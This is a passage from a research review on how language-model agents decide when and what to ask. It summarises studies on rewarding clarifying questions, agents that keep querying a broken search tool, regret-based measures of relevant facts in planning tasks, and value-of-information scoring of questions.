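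Further training also did not reliably repair a gap in the examples. Murphy and Saenz removed most of the high-risk patients from the imitation data for the chest and abdominal task. The resulting model could still find a near-optimal sequence of questions for all 14 high-risk test patients if it had 12 attempts. After training with credit for each question, it made fewer terrible decisions about these patients, but it found a near-optimal sequence for only two of them.

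### Rewarding a question for what the reply changes

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) comes closer to rewarding a question for its effect on the decision. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a language model to answer requests that may be ambiguous. A typical request is for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can question a user simulated by GPT-4o, which has access to the intended year.

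For each question, CIGAsk calculates a counterfactual information gain:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

A frozen copy of the language model supplies the probabilities, so the scoring doesn't shift as the trained model changes. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question earns about 0.42 points. If the agent asks only for "more context" and the user repeats the original request, the gain is close to zero.

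This is better targeted than rewarding any reduction in uncertainty, because a reply earns points only if it bears on the correct answer. It still differs from the value of information. A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 90% earns 0.12 points, even though the model would probably have given the same answer without it.

CIGAsk also uses labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn and tested the resulting models on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. They measured answer quality from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer.

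| Rewards, in addition to answer quality | Answer quality | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and ambiguity labels | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity labels only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The information gain improved the questions, but the model learned when to ask mainly from labels in which people had marked the requests that needed a question. Without these labels it rarely asked, even though a good question earned credit immediately.

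The full version also asks many unnecessary questions. Only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, the model would ask questions in response to roughly 14 ambiguous requests and 22 clear ones out of every 100. The 0.3-point penalty should discourage this, but the main version has no ordinary query cost to set against each question's benefit. The problem may depend on the underlying model, because the same method applied to Gemma-2-9B asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. All of these results come from single training runs.

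The quality of the answers during training also matters. When a smaller language model played the user, its reply was consistent with the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases the researchers checked. The agent trained with it asked about 46.2% of ambiguous requests. Asking less is reasonable when a user's answers are usually wrong, but an agent trained this way may ask a reliable user too few questions.

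### When the tasks change

An agent can do well on new cases of a familiar kind without having learned what its decisions depend on. Suppose a robot with memory trains only on Late Forks, where the better turn varies from task to task. It can earn the highest possible return by learning to ask wherever it has two moves to choose from. On an Early Fork, a robot with this habit would miss most of the relevant rewards, but testing it on more Late Forks would never reveal the problem.

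In the most direct test of this kind, Liu and colleagues trained AFK on some pairs of tasks and tested it on pairs it had not seen together. It found a boxed object among dangerous tiles 22.1% of the time, compared with 90.3% when it had trained on that combination. On another new pair it succeeded 35.6% of the time, compared with 100%. Some ability did carry over, since the agent with plain training scored 0% and 0.2% on these pairs even after training on them directly. But most of AFK's ability depended on practising the particular combination. We can't tell from the success rates alone whether it asked the wrong questions or failed to use the answers.

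Nobody tested an ARIA table on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, but the tables suggest that it would do poorly. When the cheap model is about to deliver clean-looking work and has had no advice, all three tables trained on SWE-bench consult the advisor, and none of the three trained on τ²-bench does. Even on a single benchmark, separate training runs often produced different choices. On Terminal-Bench, the three tables made the same choice in only 6 of the 17 possible situations. ARIA seems to have learned when advice tends to help in one kind of work. That is useful to a company that does a lot of that work, but ARIA has no way to detect what the cheap model is missing.

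Murphy and Saenz drew their test patients from the same simulator as the training patients, with the same findings, values and query cost. Their results therefore can't show whether the agent would drop a question that no longer affected the treatment. Murphy and Saenz plan to test the agent on a separate clinical benchmark.

Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk on two other sets of ambiguous questions, which shows that the training method works elsewhere but not that a trained agent can adapt. They also tested the agent trained on PACIFIC on two sets of general-knowledge questions it had never seen. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, so it hadn't learned to ask every time. Some of its questions were sensible. When asked who won the best-director Oscar "this month", it asked which year the user meant, though it would also have learned to ask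 that from financial tables with several years of figures. The researchers measured its accuracy on these sets only when it had to answer directly, so it isn't known whether its questions led to better answers.

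## Do language-model agents ask about what their decisions depend on?

Most language-model agents get no special training in when to ask. They receive a request and some tools, and at each step the model writes a search, a question to the user or a final answer. In ReAct, one of the most common designs, the choice between asking and acting is implicit in the text the model generates, and the model makes it without using explicit beliefs or weighing the drawbacks of either option (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*).

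A language-model agent acting on its own resembles a model-free learner, because it goes straight from the conversation so far to its next action without calculating a value for any question. The label fits only loosely, since a language model has learned a lot about how the world works from text and may reason in writing about what an answer would change before it asks. A program built around the model can also make the combined system close to a model-based agent. It has the model list possible situations and predict the answer in each, then works out the best action after each answer and uses the results to score the question. The same network can therefore be part of either kind of agent, so "model-free" and "model-based" describe the procedure better than the network.

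### Searching with a broken tool

An agent whose search tool returns nothing useful should eventually stop searching. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using questions that need facts from two of the ten paragraphs in a small library. The agent could take up to eight actions, including its final answer. The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from another question's library. In some runs the tool failed throughout or from the third result onward. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, or never failed. An agent would do badly in some runs if it always gave up at the first bad result or if it never gave up.

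The study tested seven agents: four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to search. To measure each model's judgment separately from its actions, the study copied the conversation before each action and asked the model, on the copy, whether the last result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so the question couldn't influence its next action.

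The six agents with usable records labeled the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Four of the six also labeled a relevant paragraph useful at least 77% of the time when they first saw it, so those four weren't labeling everything useless.

Most of the agents kept searching after judging five results in a row useless. Five of the seven then answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered one out of 292, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one out of 284. The exceptions were Search-R1, which answered 18%, and Claude Sonnet 5, though even it used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where, in a parallel run, it had judged five results in a row useless.

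These extra searches lowered accuracy because an agent that ran out of actions gave no answer. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after the fifth useless result, it answered 114 of the 284 questions correctly from memory. The three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered at that point, and at most 7% if they kept searching.

The agents might have believed that another search would help, so Zhang and colleagues also asked the three smallest models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering. The models' actions didn't follow these estimates. When Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering, it answered only 5% of the time.

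### Stopping on evidence or on time

If an agent does stop after many useless results, it may only be reacting to the number of steps it has taken. Zhang and colleagues separate the two explanations by comparing decisions at the same step:

contrast = P(agent answers, if it judged every result so far useless) − P(agent answers, if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful)

The contrast combines this difference across decisions made after three to six results. An agent that always answers after its fifth result, whatever it has seen, has a contrast of zero. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up has a positive contrast. A negative contrast means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful, which can be sensible. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis to separate the effect of useful evidence from that of useless results.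 In the three smallest models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

They then tried several ways to get the agents to stop. The table shows success for two of the models, averaged over all the failure patterns.

| Change | Llama-3.1-8B, success | Llama-3.1-8B, contrast | Qwen3-32B, success | Qwen3-32B, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
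| None | 26.3% | −0.02 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 26.9% | −0.19 | 51.7% | 0.01 |
| Permission, plus a stated budget | 31.2% | −0.10 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| Permission, budget and c = 0.05 per search | 31.7% | −0.17 | 57.5% | 0.09 |
| Permission, plus a written rule to answer after five useless results | 26.7% | 0.09 | 52.6% | 0.08 |
| The same rule, enforced by the program | 32.8% | 0.37 | 57.2% | 0.33 |

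Telling the agents their action budget raised success about as much as enforcing the rule, but mostly the agents just answered before they ran out of actions. When the tool was broken, the three smallest models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last permitted action. With a budget of 16 actions instead of eight, they typically answered on the sixteenth, making roughly twice as many searches without getting more questions right. Qwen3-32B answered only about one step later with the larger budget, but it made 46% more searches for no gain.

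A penalty for each search, which should discourage useless searches more directly, didn't stop the three smallest models from searching until the deadline. Each search lost them 0.05 points, and a correct answer was worth 1 point. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, answered almost every question, whatever its searches had returned. Its success rate was fairly good, but that doesn't show that it was weighing the evidence.

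Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the written rule, while the two other small models ignored their own judgments and answered early. The three smallest models still didn't base their decision to stop on the number of useless results, even when they were shown a running count and asked to weigh continuing against answering.

More reasoning made agents stop using the tool earlier, but did not improve their timing. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions from memory when the tool was broken, compared with 11% with it off. When the tool was going to recover after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

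The enforced rule removes the search tool after five "useless" judgments in a row, which guarantees its positive contrast. It is more informative that, with the rule, every model did better when the tool was broken, and doubling the budget no longer delayed the answers. Across all the failure patterns, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, success rose from 40% to 51% when the tool was broken throughout, but the overall gain of about 2 points, on only 100 questions, wasn't statistically significant.

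This rule doesn't calculate the value of another search. Zhang and colleagues chose five because it worked best on practice questions, where the tool either recovered within three failures or never did. When they made the tool recover after five failures, the rule lowered success by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. Like the fixed-quota rule, it needs to be tuned to the problem to work well.

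### Finding the facts that would change a plan

The search experiment tests when an agent stops asking, but gives less evidence about whether it can pick the right question from many. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *From Questions to Decisions*, using Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans, assigning nurses and blending sweets. The agent gets a request and some incomplete or outdated records. A simulated operator has the missing facts, such as a van's earlier deadline, a closed road or a nurse's lapsed certificate.

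An optimization solver calculates how much each missing fact matters:

regret of a fact = min over plans of max(loss if the records are right, loss if the fact is true)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. For any other plan, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. Unlike the value of information, which uses an average, this measure uses the worst case, so it doesn't need probabilities. Both are zero when one plan is best whether or not the fact is true.

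A fact can greatly affect the outcome even if not knowing it causes no regret. In the sweets task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. Like the reward at an unavoidable step, it causes the same loss whether or not the agent asks about it. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

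The importance of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vans taking people door to door, a 10:00 deadline for van 1 has a regret of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 if it knows all the other facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret is 0 in the first case and 0.141 in the second. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either regret is above zero.

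For comparison, the test also includes "twins", which look like relevant facts but have zero regret. For example, van 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the best plan already gets it back in time. An agent that asks about everything would learn as many twins as relevant facts. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

Tang and colleagues tested four models. Each could receive up to 15 messages from the operator and was told to ask before planning. The table shows the results for the models' first plans and the loss when a model had all the facts from the start.

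| Model | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't be carried out | Average loss | Loss with all facts | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

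All four models planned much better with complete information, so most of their losses came from missing facts. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its questions still missed 61% of the relevant facts on an average task. Those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each missed 64%. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. Tang and colleagues don't report these omissions by type of fact, so it is unclear whether the models were worse at asking about unwritten rules, for example, than about breakdowns.

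On 17 larger tasks, the weak preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of their irrelevant twins, so it asked readily without working out which facts its plan depended on.

However, the comparison with twins is somewhat unfair to the agents. Before asking, an agent doesn't know that van 2's deadline is 10:40. If the deadline could have been 9:30, and that would have changed the plan, the question was reasonable even though the answer turned out not to matter. Some tasks allow for several possible values, but most compare the records only with the true fact. The high share of unworkable plans is stronger evidence of poor questioning because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

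Later plans are a much weaker measure of how well an agent asks. If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. After revision, the average loss for GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 0.98 to 0.62, even though it had asked almost nothing. The other three models finished between 0.42 and 0.45, despite starting much further apart.

Tang and colleagues took care to make these rejections realistic. They recorded 79 sessions in which people played the operator. After a wrong plan, people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies. A simple language-model operator left it out in only 7%, which makes it easier for an agent to recover without good questions. For the main tests, they used an operator they had adjusted to match the human sessions, and it left out the fact in 48% of its replies.

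### Calculating the value of one question

The agents in Ask2Decide could use a solver to make plans, and Tang and colleagues suggest using it to rank questions too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe a general procedure for scoring questions, which works as follows:

1. The language model assigns a probability to each possible situation, such as each disease a patient might have.
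2. It writes several candidate questions with a small set of possible answers.
3. For each situation, it predicts how the user would answer.
4. It estimates new probabilities for the situations after each answer.
5. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, then subtracts the query cost.

The agent asks the question with the highest score, or acts if no score is above zero.

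Suppose a medical agent earns 10 points for a correct diagnosis and loses 0.05 points for each question. It estimates a 50% chance that the patient has irritable bowel syndrome, a 30% chance of constipation and a 20% chance of appendicitis. If it picks the most likely diagnosis now, it expects to earn 5 points. It considers asking whether the pain is on the lower right, and predicts that 20% of patients with irritable bowel syndrome, 10% of those with constipation and 90% of those with appendicitis would say "yes".

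| Disease | Probability of having it and answering "yes" | Probability of having it and answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Irritable bowel syndrome | 10% | 40% |
| Constipation | 3% | 27% |
| Appendicitis | 18% | 2% |

The agent would diagnose appendicitis after a "yes" and irritable bowel syndrome after a "no". It would be right 18% + 40% = 58% of the time and expect 5.8 points. The answer is therefore worth 0.8 points, and the question scores 0.75 after the 0.05-point deduction for asking.

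If the agent held the same beliefs in a trivial guessing game, with 1 point for a correct guess, the answer would be worth only 0.08 points. A rule that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence treats the two tasks the same, even though an agent that is 90% sure can gain at most 0.1 points from more information in the guessing game and up to 1 point in the medical task.

In one medical conversation that Dong and colleagues report, a rule of stopping at 90% confidence would have ended the questioning after nine questions, with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The scoring agent kept asking questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation. By the thirteenth question, the estimated value of asking another had dropped to 0.04 points, less than the query cost.

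### Results against tuned alternatives

Dong and colleagues tested the scoring method on guessing animals, diagnosing patients, recommending flights and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are well behind the current leaders. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and stopping at a set level of confidence. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's total scores on a mixture of animal and medical tasks, after subtracting a penalty for asking questions. The researchers chose the best alternative separately for each penalty size, whereas the scoring method had no threshold to tune.

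| Query cost, c | Scoring each question | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

Scoring questions worked best at the three lower costs but not at the two higher ones. In the last row, the agent that scored questions did worse than one that never asked. It asks only when the expected gain exceeds c, so with accurate estimates it should do at least as well on average. It was probably overestimating the value of its questions.

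The exact margins are uncertain because a fuller set of results in the same paper gives lower scores for this model and task, such as 7.38 instead of 8.64 at the lowest cost, though the method still leads there. With GPT-4.1 at that cost, a fixed schedule of up to 20 questions did slightly better than scoring (14.40 points against 14.14).

### Requests with an open-ended meaning

The possible meanings of an ordinary request are much harder to list in a calculation than 15 diseases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, has the language model write a handful of guesses about what the user wants and give each a weight. Their question-answering tests use five guesses and five candidate questions. REVOIR simulates the user's reply to each question under each guess, drafts an answer based on the updated guesses, and has the model grade that answer.

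REVOIR also considers whether the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. If a correction takes little effort, the assistant may do better to answer without asking. In tests with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections combined when corrections were allowed than it needed questions when they weren't.

REVOIR was also tested on cooking tasks where a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B and some examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask about preferences satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. A method that asked at every opportunity satisfied about 6 percentage points fewer than REVOIR. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along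 the way.

REVOIR's gains over simpler methods were smaller on ambiguous factual questions. A version that scored questions by how much they reduced uncertainty gave answers of similar quality, but with GPT-5.4-mini it asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored at most 0.55 out of 1 for correctness. A method that took a vote among 20 attempts at each step scored 0.56 with a similar number of questions, but it used up to four times as many tokens.

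Ordinary ReAct agents again asked fewer questions when they reasoned more. With GPT-5.4-mini, they asked very few at any reasoning setting above "low", and the extra reasoning didn't reliably improve their answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the model uses the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether it needs to ask.

### When the model supplies its own estimates

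Both methods are weak in that a language model supplies nearly every number in the calculation. These include the beliefs, the simulated answers and, in REVOIR, the grades that stand in for reward. If they are wrong, the calculation can give a useless question a high value.

In the medical example, a "yes" should raise the probability of appendicitis from 20% to 58%. If the model raises it to 90% instead, the question appears to be worth 1.8 points rather than 0.8. An agent that consistently updates too strongly will ask too many questions, which might explain the poor results at high query costs. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

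A missing possibility causes the opposite error, making REVOIR undervalue a question. If the user's real meaning isn't among REVOIR's five guesses, no simulated user will express it, so REVOIR assigns no value to a question that would reveal it. The robot with the sticking door had the same problem, because its model of the door assigned no value to a useful query.

REVOIR has some protection against a poor model of the user. Its internal model of the user differed from the simulated user in the tests, and REVOIR still performed well when the researchers made the simulated user inattentive. In 72 of 89 cases, human judges agreed with the simulator on whether to accept an answer. But the users in the tests were language models, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

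Both methods also look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. In Ask2Decide, the 25-minute ride limit mattered only once the agent knew other facts, so a question about it could get a one-step score of zero based on the records alone.

### Questions about how the environment works

A program that simulates the results of its actions also needs a good model of the environment. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) have an agent write the questions that determine what it learns about the environment. Their method, AAWM, prompts a small language model to write three beliefs about the environment and three open questions whose answers could change its next action. In a simulated kitchen, one question might be whether it has to open a fridge before putting food inside.

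The agent doesn't ask anyone these questions while it works. The method searches recorded moves for relevant evidence, and a larger language model uses it to write answers and correct mistaken beliefs. The small model trains on this text, then learns the task by imitation and reinforcement learning. The usual alternative trains the model to predict what it will see after each action, including details that don't affect its choices. The table shows the final success rates, averaged over three runs.

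| Task | Model size | No training on dynamics | Predicting the next observation | Answering the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 1.5 billion | 74.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 7 billion | 84.6% | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 1.5 billion | 59.4% | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 7 billion | 70.6% | 73.2% | 76.6% |

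The gains were largest on some of the harder household tasks. For the smaller model, success at cooling an object and putting it away rose from 60.7% with next-observation training to 71.7% with AAWM.

Part of the improvement may come from the larger, 30-billion-parameter model. On the household tasks, that model generated AAWM's training text, while the alternative trained on raw observations. On the shopping task, it generated material for both methods, and AAWM still did better. Cai and colleagues also report that the agent's own beliefs and questions contribute to the gain.

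These results are encouraging for learning a transition model focused on what matters for decisions, but they cover only the two small models. The method also doesn't penalize queries or check the agent's claim that an answer could change its next action.
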